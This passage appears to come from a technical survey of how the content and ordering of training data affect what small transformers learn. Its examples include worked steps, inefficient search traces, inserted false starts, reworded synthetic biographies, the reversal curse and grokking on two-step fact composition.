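If no equation subtracts a variable, one can ignore the variables and add up the signed numbers in any order. The first example gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. But if the second equation is *b* = 3 − *a*, the 6 and the 2 must be subtracted, which gives 4 + 3 − 6 − 2 = −1, or 22 modulo 23. Subtracting a variable flips the sign of every number that went into it, so the network has to work out which equations depend on which. A network that only added up signed numbers, and guessed whenever that failed, would get about 35% of five-equation problems right, and the trained network did only slightly better.

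This shortcut fails on two thirds of the five-equation problems in the training data, so the general procedure gives a lower loss, as it does on path-star graphs. Rarity explains part of the failure. Only about 98 of the 25,000 templates for five-equation problems subtract a variable in all four places. In later runs that started from a pretrained GPT-2, accuracy on such problems in random order rose from 8% to 26% with twice as many templates, and to 44% with 500,000 templates for five-equation problems. Lin and colleagues conclude that more data does not remove the underlying flaw, but the trend would also fit a network that just needs more examples. Rarity cannot fully explain the failure of the networks trained from scratch, because they also failed on problems with a single subtracted variable, the most common kind. Doubling their number of layers did not help.

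The network trained on ordered equations had an easier task than one might infer from its scores, because each variable came from the equation just before and the network never had to match names. The iGSM networks have to match names across shuffled sentences, and they succeed when they write out their steps. But they also trained on far more text than the 850,000 short equation examples. Isolating the effect of the steps would require retraining on the same shuffled equations with the intermediate values written out.

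### Steps that join facts never seen together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why Think Step by Step?*, suggest that worked steps help when each training example covers only a local part of a problem. They generated training text from sets of random variables that influence one another, with only a few variables in each example. They tested the network on how one variable depended on another that had never appeared with it. The network's estimates improved when it wrote out the variables in between, but only if the training examples had grouped variables that influence each other directly.

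A chain of three variables shows why. Suppose that *A*, *B* and *C* are each 0 or 1 equally often, that *B* equals *A* 90% of the time, and that *C* equals *B* 90% of the time. Some training examples show *A* with *B* and others show *B* with *C*, but none shows *A* with *C*. The true relation is

$$P(C{=}1 \mid A{=}1) = \sum_{b} P(C{=}1 \mid B{=}b)\,P(B{=}b \mid A{=}1) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

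A network that first writes a value for *B* and then one for *C* uses only relations that appear in its training text, and over many samples it produces *C* = 1 82% of the time, which is the correct rate. The training text gives no direct evidence about *C* given *A* alone. If the network uses the overall frequency of *C* = 1 instead, it predicts 50%, and its average loss is 0.69 nats, compared with 0.47 for the true probabilities. More text of the same kind would not help, because the loss has no term for this prediction. Prystawski, Li and Goodman prove that such a gap exists for chains of variables when an idealised predictor learns only from neighbouring pairs.

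This account applies less directly to the arithmetic problems, where every training example contains both the whole question and its answer. The loss on these problems does reward the right prediction, but the network has to learn several calculations from a single answer token. Worked steps can help in both cases, though for different reasons.

### Efficient and inefficient traces

In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) found that the shortest correct solution was not the best one to teach on a shortest-path task. Their graphs have a source, a destination and several layers of nodes in between. Directed edges run from each layer to the next, with edge weights from 1 to 5. The model has to find the path with the lowest total weight.

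Each training example has three parts. The question lists all the arrows and their weights, layer by layer. The trace is a series of steps, each giving a path from the source and its total weight. The answer repeats the path to the destination with the lowest total weight. The network was a three-layer decoder with 28.5 million parameters, trained from scratch with no loss on the question. About 340,000 examples without the trace were not enough for the network to solve the larger graphs.

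Take a small graph with source S, destination T and these arrows:

- S → A costs 3 and S → B costs 1
- A → C costs 1, B → C costs 1 and B → D costs 4
- C → T costs 2 and D → T costs 1

The table shows an efficient and an inefficient trace for it.

| Step | Layer by layer | Depth first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S A: 3 | S A: 3 |
| 2 | S B: 1 | S A C: 4 |
| 3 | S A C: 4 | S A C T: 6 |
| 4 | S B D: 5 | S B: 1 |
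| 5 | S B C: 2 | S B C: 2 |
| 6 | S B D T: 6 | S B C T: 4 |
| 7 | S B C T: 4 | S B D: 5 |
| 8 | | S B D T: 6 |

Both traces give the answer S B C T, with a total weight of 4. The efficient trace uses dynamic programming, which finds the lowest-weight path to every node in one layer before moving to the next, so it uses each arrow only once. The depth-first trace reaches T through A, then reaches C by a lower-weight path and has to repeat the step from C to T. On the graphs used in the experiments, the efficient traces averaged 33 steps and the depth-first ones 58.

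With a budget of 128 million training tokens, the network trained on depth-first traces found the lowest-weight path most often, although it trained on about a third fewer graphs. The network trained on efficient traces came second. A third network, trained on traces in which the next arrow was picked at random regardless of depth, came last, even though its traces were longer than the efficient ones (43 steps on average). When the depth-first and efficient networks each trained on about 200,000 graphs instead, the advantage of depth-first traces was even larger.

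Alberghi and colleagues explain this through next-token confidence, the average probability the network gives to the tokens of the trace and answer. Confidence was highest for depth-first traces and lowest for random ones, which matches the order of the accuracies. A depth-first step usually extends the path from the previous step, so the network can more easily predict what comes next. They conclude that next-token predictors are biased towards long, systematic traces.

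But part of the difference in confidence arises because the program that wrote the traces put arrows at the same depth in random order. In the small graph, the efficient trace can list the first two arrows in 2 orders, the next three in 6 and the last two in 2, which makes 24 equally likely traces. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of ln 24, about 3.18 nats, on these choices. The depth-first trace has only two random choices (A or B first, and C or D first after B), so its minimum loss on them is ln 4, about 1.39 nats. The difference grows quickly in larger graphs, since ten arrows between two layers can appear in more than 3.6 million orders.

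The efficient traces were therefore also less predictable. In an appendix, Alberghi and colleagues mention that the random order may be why the network trained on efficient traces still sometimes extended a suboptimal path. Listing the arrows within each layer in numerical order would remove all the free choices without lengthening the trace. Until someone trains a network on such traces, the experiment is stronger evidence for a benefit from predictable traces than for a benefit from inefficient ones.

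One experiment tested whether length alone helps by writing every step of the efficient traces twice in a row. The doubled traces had 65 steps, more than the depth-first ones, but they slightly lowered accuracy for the same token budget. Predictability alone cannot be enough either, since half of the doubled steps were copies of the step before and therefore easy to predict.

When the program repeated steps at random instead, the trained network found the minimum-weight path for only 18% of graphs and wrote 231 steps on average under greedy generation, which always picks the most probable token. Sampling tokens according to the network's probabilities raised accuracy to 81% and shortened the traces to 74 steps. The network had learned a good deal about the task, but greedy generation trapped it in loops. Sampling also improved the network trained on random-order traces, from 82% to 87%, so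 greedy generation accounted for some of that network's apparent disadvantage.

### Mistakes followed by corrections

The depth-first traces backtrack, but every step in them is true. In Part 2.2 of their series, Ye and colleagues put mistakes into the iGSM solutions. Before each sentence of a solution, the program inserts a false start with a fixed probability, beginning to define a quantity that cannot be computed yet and then printing a marker that withdraws the attempt. In the manatee problem, the solution might begin to define the salivary glands per manatee before it has worked out the number of manatees. After each false start, the program may insert another with the same probability, so a rate of 0.5 averages one false start per correct sentence.

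Ye and colleagues kept the number of training tokens the same, so networks with more false starts in their data saw fewer problems. They also tried two easier ways to make false starts. These can wrongly withdraw a quantity that was ready to compute. The table shows the percentage of medium problems with 23 operations that the network solved when the question came last.

| Quantity named in the false start | No false starts | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.2 | Rate 0.5 |
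|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that is not ready | 77.7 | 90.6 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
| One from later in the solution | 77.7 | 90.1 | 91.0 | 61.1 |
| Any one not yet mentioned in the solution | 77.7 | 81.6 | 87.1 | 83.2 |

Genuine mistakes at a rate of 0.5 also raised accuracy from 78.3% to 94.5% when the question came first, and from 84.0% to 93.9% on hard problems with 32 operations. These figures are again the best of several results, and the replication by Puduppully and colleagues showed how much runs can differ at 23 operations. The gains appear in all four versions of the data and mostly grow with the rate of false starts, which makes them stronger evidence than a single gain of this size would be.

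At a rate of 0.2, the training text has one false start for every four correct sentences, but the trained network made fewer than 0.3 per problem, even on long problems. The network learned to predict false starts, but greedy generation, which picks the most probable option, rarely produces them. If two quantities are ready, eight are not, and half of all attempts in the training text are false starts, then each ready quantity has a probability of 0.25 and each of the others about 0.06, so the network picks a ready one. At a rate of 0.5, the network made two to four false starts per problem, but its correct solutions still contained almost no unnecessary quantities on the ordinary tests.

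Removing the mistaken words from the loss, which changes the objective, made little difference to accuracy. The change in the text alone produced nearly all of the gain.

The false starts may help because they train the network to check whether each quantity it has just named is ready to be calculated. In clean solutions, the name of a quantity is always followed by its calculation, so the network never has to predict whether the quantity was ready. With false starts at a rate of 0.5, about half of the names are followed by the marker instead. A network that could not tell the two cases apart would incur a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, each time, so learning to check lowers the next-token loss. This would also explain why false starts taken from later in the solution do harm when they are common, since the marker then often follows a quantity that was ready.

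The network may also benefit because it can withdraw a mistake during the test. At a rate of 0.2, it solved 14 more problems in every 100, and even 0.3 withdrawals per problem could account for that gain. Blocking the marker during generation and measuring how much of the gain remains could separate the two explanations.

Detecting errors was not enough to teach the network to correct them. Ye and colleagues applied a probe with 99% accuracy to a network trained on clean solutions, to detect quantities that were not ready to be computed. Whenever the probe found one, the program deleted the sentence and let the network try again. This raised accuracy on the 23-operation problems only from 78% to 80%. Training a small set of added weights on solutions with false starts did not significantly improve accuracy either. Continued training of all the weights did work, but it took at least as much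 training as using such solutions from the start.

### A hint about the goal, placed early

On path-star graphs, the difficult prediction comes before any step that could help with it. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore copied part of the later path to the beginning of the answer. In the twelve-arm example, the path 29, 12, 6, 59, 2 might become 29, (59), 12, 6, 59, 2, with marker tokens in place of the brackets. The copied part never includes the goal or the difficult first node, 12. Half of the training examples were unchanged. The loss is the usual one except that it skips the opening marker, so the network does not have to predict where the copied part was inserted.

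When trained on ordinary answers, the network scored at chance on every kind of graph tested. With hints in the training data, it solved all graphs with two, five or twenty arms of five nodes. It solved them even when it wrote only the path, without a hint, which shows that the hints had improved what it learned during training.

On graphs with two arms of ten nodes, the network still guessed when it wrote the plain path. When the program supplied the opening marker and the network wrote its own hint first, accuracy reached 91% if the training hints had come from random parts of the path, and 57% if they had always come from the same part. Thankaraj and colleagues suspect that the random choice acts as a regulariser. The result also fits the explanation for Frydenlund's repairs, since random hints train the network on searches of different lengths before the true earlier nodes can reveal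 the answer.

A similar change helped on a harder task, in which the network writes out the steps of an algorithm that finds groups of nodes that can all reach one another. On 15-node graphs, hints taken from random later states of the algorithm raised accuracy from 27% to 48% in ordinary generation, and to 51% when the network wrote its own hint.

All of these networks started from Llama 3.2, a language model of about a billion parameters already trained on ordinary text. The comparison between training sets is still fair because the baseline started from the same weights. But the prior training may have made the hints usable. A version with three billion parameters solved both the two-arm and five-arm graphs with five nodes per arm without any hints. Small networks trained from scratch might not respond the same way.

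### Longer text and fewer problems

When solutions differ in length, an experimenter can match training sets on the number of tokens or the number of problems, but not both. Alberghi and colleagues compared their traces both ways, and networks trained on the depth-first traces did better each time, so neither extra tokens nor extra problems can explain that result. Ye and colleagues matched only the number of tokens, which put the solutions with false starts at a disadvantage because the network saw fewer problems. In the arithmetic study, the network that failed had more training data, with about 850,000 shuffled examples against roughly 200,000 in order.

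A network that writes a longer answer also has more computation available for the same problem, because every extra token is another pass through the layers. This could contribute to the success of the depth-first traces and the false starts. The repeated steps and the badly chosen false starts show that extra text does not help by itself, but they do not show how well the useful text would work without the extra computation. The path-star hints provide the cleanest evidence on this point, because the network wrote the same kind of answer as the baseline and still went from 5% to 100% on graphs with twenty arms.

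That result suggests that the content of the training text matters more than its length, at least for path-star graphs. Predicting a hint requires a short search before the long one, much as predicting a false start requires checking whether a quantity is ready. In both cases, the next token in the new text depends on part of the hidden calculation, so the unchanged objective can reward that part. The arithmetic problems without written steps have no such intermediate target, and the network trained on them learned a rule that works on a third of the longest training problems.

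## Synthetic biographies: when stored facts can be retrieved and used

Most of the networks described so far could read the facts they needed in the prompt. A language model often has to recall facts from its training text instead. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied this in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small transformers on biographies of invented people and on questions about some of those people, then tested them with questions about the others. When each person had one biography, the network memorised the text but could answer few of the test questions. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, it answered nearly all of the questions. The next-token objective was the same in both cases.

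### A hundred thousand invented people

A program gives each of 100,000 people a unique full name and picks five attributes at random from 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. The sixth attribute, the city where the person works, is always the location of their employer's headquarters.

Each biography has six sentences, one per attribute, and the program picks each sentence from about 50 templates. In the basic version, the attributes always come in the same order. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, spent her early years in Princeton, attended MIT, studied communications, and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Her name appears only in the first sentence, and the others use a pronoun.

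There are also six questions per person, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" An answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly. The main network, a 12-layer transformer with 124 million parameters, first trains from scratch on everyone's biographies. It is then fine-tuned on the questions and answers for half of the people and tested on the questions about the other half.

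This split shows whether the network can extract facts from the biographies, because the test answers appear nowhere else in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li call the test out-of-distribution, but it is in-distribution under the definition used here, since both halves come from the same generator.

### One biography or five

After about 540 passes through the basic biographies, the network predicted the first token of each attribute with more than 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it answered those questions almost perfectly, but it correctly answered only 9.7% of questions about the other half.

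Even the 9.7% figure overstates what the model could recall in general. It got 33% of birth dates right, but the birth date always comes straight after the name. Always answering "New York" would get 13.7% of work cities right. Together, these two scores would contribute about 7.8 of the 9.7 points.

A larger network of 682 million parameters also failed, even after 1,350 passes. Fine-tuning probably had not erased the facts, because accuracy was still very low when Allen-Zhu and Li froze the original weights and trained only small additions to them.

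The table shows how accuracy changed when they changed the biographies instead.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about held-out people (%) |
|---|---|
| One, in the usual order | 9.7 |
| One, in a random order | 4.4 |
| Five with the same wording, in random orders | 70 |
| Five with different wording, in the usual order | 41 |
| Five with different wording, in random orders | 96.6 |

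The network and the training settings stayed the same, so these differences come from the data. The networks with five biographies per person processed each text only about a fifth as often. Translating the biographies into French also raised accuracy, to about 40%.

### What the network links to the name

Memorising a fixed biography is not enough because a network can reach a low next-token loss without linking each fact to the person's name. By the time the network predicts Anya's university, it has read her name, birth date and birth city. There are about 13.4 million combinations of date and city, so more than 99% of people have a unique one. A network could ignore the name and learn that whoever was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996 attended MIT. It would have almost the same loss as a network that links MIT to Anya, but it couldn't answer a question that gives only her name.

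If the sentence about the university comes first, however, the network can predict the university only from the name, so a direct link between the two lowers the loss. With random sentence order, relying on the shortcut therefore raises the loss, just as it does in addition when the second number is nonzero.

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out what the trained networks had linked to the name. Much as in the iGSM study, they ran the network on a biography, stopped just before each attribute in turn, and probed the last layer for all six attributes.

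With one biography in the usual order, the probe identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the last token before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The name, date, city and university together were not enough to identify the employer, so the network probably also relied on the wording of the sentence about the employer. With five reworded and shuffled biographies, the probe identified all six attributes almost perfectly before the text mentioned any of them.

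A second probe read the attributes from an input containing only the person's name. Across the datasets, its accuracy closely matched the network's accuracy on questions. The network could evidently answer questions when it had linked the attributes directly to the name.

The results for a single shuffled biography suggest that the network can link a name only to whichever fact comes first. The birth city comes first for one person in six. If the probe identified the first token of the city for those people and otherwise guessed the most common answer, which is right 2.5% of the time, it would be correct in about 16.7 + 0.833 × 2.5 ≈ 18.8% of cases. The actual figure was 19.2%.

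More varied text produced links between names and attributes beyond those in these direct examples. When a person has five shuffled biographies, a given attribute has only about a 60% chance (1 − (5/6)<sup>5</sup>) of coming first in at least one of them. Yet the probe could identify nearly every attribute from the name.

Even then, any fixed order left in the text affected what the network learned. In one dataset, the birth date always came before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before the work city, but the order of the three pairs varied. The probe became much better at identifying the second attribute of a pair once the network had read the first. The network had partly linked the two attributes to each other instead of linking both to the name.

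### Rewording only some of the biographies

Real training text covers some people much more thoroughly than others. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by adding another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. The original people still had one shuffled biography each. They fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities, then tested it on questions about the original people.

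Accuracy rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the original people's biographies had not changed. With more realistic biographies written by the language model Llama, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Probes showed that the network now linked more of the original people's attributes directly to their names.

So the network doesn't need varied text about every person. It could memorise the original people's biographies with or without linking each fact directly to the person's name, and training on the celebrities' biographies seems to have made the direct link more likely. This effect carried over only between similar texts. The benefit was smaller when the celebrities' biographies were shuffled but the original people's kept the usual order. Replacing the celebrity biographies with Wikipedia articles and books improved the network's English, but it still answered questions about the original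 people poorly.

Later work also uses rewording. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) analyses an idealised network trained on frequent facts in several phrasings and rare facts in only one. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that further training on a small collection of documents is ineffective by itself, so it generates a larger synthetic collection from those documents before training.

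### Mixing in the questions earlier

The network could also learn from single biographies in the usual order if its initial training included some questions. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed everyone's biographies with questions and answers about half of the people, and accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%. With biographies written by Llama, accuracy reached 77.7%.

The texts were the same as in the experiment that scored 9.7%, and only their timing and proportions differed. Questions and answers made up about 80% of the mixed training text. The network learned these first, then the biographies of the same people, and only later could it answer questions about everyone else. Since a question gives only the name, the early practice probably taught the network to link attributes to names before it settled on another way to memorise the biographies.

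Allen-Zhu and Li compare training on the biographies and questions together to studying for a test from past exam papers, and consider it less natural than learning the facts first. Its success still shows that a network can learn to answer the questions with the next-token objective and fixed biographies. The failure also depended on the order of training, since the same questions did not help once the network had memorised the biographies.

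### Using a fact without writing it down

In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li tested what a network can do with facts it recalls well, using four kinds of task: retrieval, classification, comparison and inverse search. For classification and comparison, they used a network that had been trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person and could recall nearly all birth months and 98% of majors.

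Retrieval was mostly easy, but the order of the text mattered. A network could give Anya's full birth date but fail to give the year alone. Dates in the biographies always had the form "October 2, 1996", so the network had only ever predicted a year after reading the month and day. Order also mattered for some pairs of attributes. If the employer always came before the work city in the biographies, the network could list them in that order but did much worse when the question asked for the city first. When the attributes appeared in shuffled order, it could answer in either order.

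One classification task asked whether a person was born in an even month. For Anya, the network has to recall that she was born in October, the tenth month, and answer "Yes". Fine-tuning used either answers alone or a mix in which half of the answers began with a worked step ("October. Yes."). The table shows the percentage of correct answers about held-out people, where guessing gives 50%. The last column shows how often the network wrote the correct month when it used the step.

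| People in fine-tuning | No steps | Steps in training only | Steps in training and test | Correct month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 60.4 | 65.2 | 77.8 | 64.5 |
| 5,000 | 67.3 | 72.7 | 87.3 | 80.3 |
| 10,000 | 75.9 | 80.3 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
| 25,000 | 86.4 | 91.1 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| 50,000 | 95.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 99.2 |

When the network did not write the month before answering, it needed far more training examples than the task seems to require. The rule only divides 12 months into two groups, so a dozen well-chosen examples would specify it. When the network did write the month, nearly all of its remaining errors came from recalling the wrong one. With 10,000 people, it wrote the right month 91.0% of the time. If it guessed between the two possible answers in the other cases, it would answer 95.5% of questions correctly, close to the actual 94.2%.

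The network eventually learned to classify months without the step. The gap is much larger on harder tasks. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each major a "luckiness" number from 0 to 99 and asked about these numbers. The table shows results after fine-tuning on 50,000 people.

| Task | Guessing | No steps | Steps in training only | Steps in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two people has the later birth month | 54.2 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
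| The major's number modulo 5 | 20.0 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 99.3 |
| Which of two people has the luckier major | 50.5 | 53.9 | 55.0 | 99.6 |
| Difference between two majors' numbers | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 98.4 |

The worked steps help mainly when the network writes them during the test. Training on them improved the accuracy of direct answers by a few points at most in these tasks. Fine-tuning the network to recall single attributes beforehand made little difference either, so poor recall was not the main problem.

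Calculating with a recalled fact seems harder than giving it another name. Without written steps, the network gave the major's full number correctly for 91.7% of people, but gave that number modulo 5 correctly for only 31.6%. The full number identifies the major, but the remainder leaves 20 possibilities, so it gives the network much less information about which fact to recall, as in the arithmetic problems without written steps.

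In larger experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li used a 24-layer network, five million people and up to 2.5 million training examples. They write that ranking majors without steps remained barely better than guessing, but they report accuracies of 69.7% and 73.0% for two versions of the network. Their description does fit subtraction, where the two versions scored 1.2% and 3.8%. The evidence supports the claim that learning without steps is very inefficient, but not that it is impossible for every task.

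### From the attributes back to the name

Inverse search means finding the person who fits a description. Even when the question gave all six attributes and asked only for the first name, accuracy on held-out people was close to zero. It stayed there with reworded and shuffled biographies, larger networks and millions of people. Mixing the inverse questions into the initial training did not help either. Writing out an intermediate step is little help, because the network can't recall anything about the person until it has found the name.

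Other researchers found the same failure at about the same time and called it the reversal curse. A model that learns "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the failure to left-to-right training and call it a fundamental limitation of generative language models.

Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the failure on inverse search, where the network must name a person from their attributes, by changing only the biographies. They moved the name to the second sentence, the third sentence or the end, so that some attributes came before it. Accuracy improved, although training still ran from left to right. They point out that this is no longer truly inverse search, because the network has now practised predicting the name from the attributes. But the improvement shows that the objective alone cannot explain the failure.

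The information needed for the reverse answer is already present in a network that predicts the biographies well. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{name} \mid \text{attributes}) \propto P(\text{name})\, P(\text{attributes} \mid \text{name})$$

If the name always comes first in training, no term in the next-token loss trains the network to produce the name from a single prompt that starts with the attributes. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes a related result for a one-layer model, in which training on "A is B" strengthens the weight from A to B but not the one from B to A. One could still find the name by running the network on all 100,000 names and picking the one that makes the attributes most probable.

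### Left-to-right prediction or missing order

A network can fail to reverse a fact even after training on many other facts in both orders. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested whether such examples teach a network that the relation works in both directions, using transformers trained from scratch on 20,000 facts about 1,000 invented entities. The training text gave 19,800 of the facts in both orders and the other 200 only forwards. A network trained to predict the next token scored near 0% on the reverse of those 200 facts.

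With ordinary next-token training, the network therefore seemed to need the reverse of each particular fact, and general practice with reversals was not enough. In the celebrity experiment, by contrast, varied text about some people helped the network answer questions about others. But that network had still predicted every attribute from text that began with the person's name, whereas this one had never predicted A from B for the held-out facts.

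Coda-Forno and colleagues then changed how the network trained on the same facts. A network that read in both directions and learned to fill in hidden words answered every held-out reversal correctly. This shows that the objective matters for these data, although the network also lacked a causal mask. When training never hid A, accuracy fell to 0%, even though the network could still read in both directions. Training therefore has to make A a target while B is available as input, and the direction of reading does not explain the success.

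Their other method achieves this almost entirely by editing the text. Before each forward fact, such as "A > B", the program adds a copy with some words blanked out, such as "[blank] > B". The network is still an ordinary left-to-right decoder, but it now sees B before it has to predict A. The only change to the objective is that the blanked copy doesn't count towards the loss. The network scored 99.5% on the held-out reversals.

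The two explanations are therefore compatible. Next-token training teaches a model to predict an answer from a clue only when the clue comes before the answer in the text. If a fact always appears in one order, the model doesn't learn to predict it in the reverse order. The objective and the data together cause this failure, and changing either can fix it.

### Repairs through the data

The most direct fix is to include each fact in both orders. Coda-Forno and colleagues warn that this can distort the statistics of the language or require someone to write paraphrases. Allen-Zhu and Li also suggest adding line numbers to important documents. If each line's number appears both before and after it, a model can find the preceding line by writing the current line's number, subtracting one and recalling the line with that number. Each step then follows an order found in the training text.

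In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to fix the reversal curse without training on the reversed facts. They add statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to training data that contains facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob." The added statements change which solution gradient descent tends to reach, even though they seem to contain no information.

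A simplified case with one couple shows why. Let the columns of a matrix stand for the input (Alice, then Bob) and the rows for the output (also Alice, then Bob). The entry *x* is the reverse link, from Bob to Alice. The first matrix comes from the forward fact alone, and the second also includes the two identity statements:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & x \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

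In their one-layer model, gradient descent favours the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that separate right answers from wrong ones by a fixed margin. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it tends to be small when the rows and columns repeat a simple pattern. For the first matrix, the norm is 1 + |*x*|, which is smallest when *x* = 0 and there is no reverse link. For the second, adding the reverse link lowers the norm from about 2.24 at *x* = 0 to 2 at *x* = 1.

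Ma and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any number of pairs. A model trained only on forward facts gives every possible partner for Bob the same score, while a model also trained on the identity statements gives Alice the highest score. The proof fixes the attention weights and represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". The model therefore starts out with the relation between the two words, which Ma and colleagues justify by saying that a language model would learn it in pretraining.

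Their experiments therefore used a pretrained model with about a billion parameters. Fine-tuning it on facts and identity statements raised its success rate on reversal tasks from near zero to 50%. This is good evidence that a model can learn some reversals without seeing them in its fine-tuning data, but the pretraining may have been essential. A network trained from scratch would first have to learn that "husband" and "wife" are opposites. The networks of Coda-Forno and colleagues failed on held-out reversals even after thousands of examples in both orders.

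## Combining stored facts: two-step inference and paths through a memorised graph

The questions about invented people needed at most one stored fact per person. Many questions need two facts, the first of which determines which second fact to look up. To find the year Barack's wife was born, one has to recall that she is Michelle and then recall when Michelle was born. Small transformers can learn to do this without writing "Michelle" as an intermediate step. Researchers disagree about whether these models can also do it with facts that were never combined with others during training, and the answer seems to depend on the kind of facts and the design of the network.

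### Composing two facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, generated a random collection of facts about 2,000 entities, using 200 relations. Each entity is the subject of 20 facts, such as (Barack, wife, Michelle), which makes 40,000 atomic facts in total. Two atomic facts that share an entity imply an inferred fact:

$$(h, r_1, b) \ \text{and}\ (b, r_2, t) \;\Rightarrow\; (h, r_1, r_2, t)$$

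The shared entity *b* is called the bridge. Given "Barack, wife, born in", the network must output 1964 as the next token, so it cannot write any intermediate steps. The loss covers only this token, so teacher forcing has no effect.

The network was an eight-layer decoder like GPT-2, trained from scratch on atomic and inferred facts together. The training data included every atomic fact, but 5% of them were never used to form the inferred facts in training. One test used new inferred facts made from the other 95%. A harder test, which Wang and colleagues call out-of-distribution, used inferred facts made from the reserved 5%.

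In their main example, the training data included about 274,000 inferred facts, or 7.2 for each atomic fact available for combination. The network reached more than 99% accuracy on the training data after about 14,000 updates, but until then its accuracy on new inferred facts had never exceeded 9.2%. With continued training on the same data, accuracy on the new facts approached 100% after around 50 times as many updates, which works out to more than a thousand passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

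The network never succeeded on the reserved facts, even after two million updates. Larger networks learned in fewer updates but behaved the same way.

### The ratio of inferred to atomic facts

The delay almost disappeared when Wang and colleagues raised the ratio of inferred to atomic facts to 18. The network then reached 96.7% accuracy on new inferred facts before it had finished fitting the training set. Changing the number of entities at a fixed ratio did not affect the lag between training and test accuracy, measured in passes through the data. Wang and colleagues conclude that grokking depends on the distribution of the data rather than on a critical amount of it, as earlier work had proposed.

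In their design, a higher ratio of inferred to atomic facts also means that training covers more of the possible combinations. Each available fact can combine with about 19 others, so a ratio of 7.2 covers about 38% of the combinations and a ratio of 18 about 95%. The network may therefore learn faster at higher ratios because it sees more inferred facts per atomic fact, or because fewer combinations are missing. Giving each entity 40 facts instead of 20 would separate the two explanations, since a ratio of 18 would then cover only about half of the combinations.

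### Where the network stores each fact

Wang and colleagues examined the network with two methods. The logit lens compares an internal vector with the output vectors of all the tokens to find which token it most resembles. Causal tracing copies internal vectors from one run into another, as Lin and colleagues did with their arithmetic problems. Together, they suggest how the trained network works out when Barack's wife was born:

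1. By layer 5, the vector at the position of "wife" represents Michelle.
2. The vector at the position of "born in" carries that relation up to layer 5 unchanged.
3. The remaining layers combine the two and retrieve 1964.

The vector for the bridge was already present by the time the network fitted the training data. The connection from that vector to the answer was very weak at first and grew during the long further training. The network had apparently memorised most inferred facts whole early on, and the second lookup developed later.

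In the example above, a network that memorised every inferred fact would hold about 314,000 facts. A network that composes them needs at most 80,000, with one copy of each atomic fact in its lower layers and at most another in its upper layers. Training used weight decay, which shrinks the weights and so favours solutions that need less storage. Wang and colleagues argue that this gradually moves the network from memorising to composing, and that a higher ratio speeds up the move because memorising then takes more storage. Consistent with this, stronger weight decay made the move happen earlier.

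The second copy also explains why the reserved facts fail. Suppose that training includes the inferred fact that Malia's mother was born in 1964. To produce it by composition, the upper layers must store Michelle's year of birth, which they can then also use to infer when Barack's wife was born. Suppose also that Anya's husband is Boris and that Boris was born in 1971, but that training includes no inferred facts built from these two. The lower layers can find Boris, and Wang and colleagues confirmed that the bridge was present at layer 5 in such cases. But by then the computation has passed the lower layers, which hold Boris's year of birth, and no training example required the upper layers to store it.

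If this explanation is right, a network that shares weights between its lower and upper layers should do better. Wang and colleagues made the first four layers share their weights with the last four, and the network then learned to compose the reserved facts, though much more slowly than the other facts. Since the data and the loss were unchanged, the original failure also depended on the architecture, and neither the next-token objective nor the data made success impossible.

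Later experiments qualify parts of this account. *How Do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, a similar from-scratch study, describes three stages: memorisation, generalisation within the training distribution, and eventually generalisation across distributions. It reports that training on atomic facts speeds up learning but is not necessary, and that the second step generalises only after training on queries with particular compositional structures. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that a network with shared weights can develop the composing circuit without a long delay if training includes enough atomic and inferred facts. It also finds that a network can grok without using such a circuit, so late generalisation alone does not show which method the network uses.

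### Comparing two facts

Comparison also needs two stored facts, but the network can look up each one without knowing the other. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities 20 attributes each, with values from an ordered list of 20. If Anya's age is 30 and Boris's is 35, the network has to output "younger" when given the attribute and the two names. The training data again included every atomic fact, but 10% of them never appeared in a comparison.

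The network again generalised only long after it had fitted the training data, but this time it also learned to compare entities using the reserved facts. Analysis of its internals suggests that this is because the lower layers retrieve the two ages in parallel, Anya's at the position of her name and Boris's at the position of his, and the upper layers only compare them. Training on the atomic facts alone already stores every fact in the lower layers, so the comparison does not require a second copy.

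In the comparison task, training at a ratio of 7.2 comparisons to each available fact covers less than 1% of the possible pairs, yet the network generalises to the rest. High coverage is therefore not always necessary, although a comparison rule with 20 possible values may be easier to learn than 200 relations.

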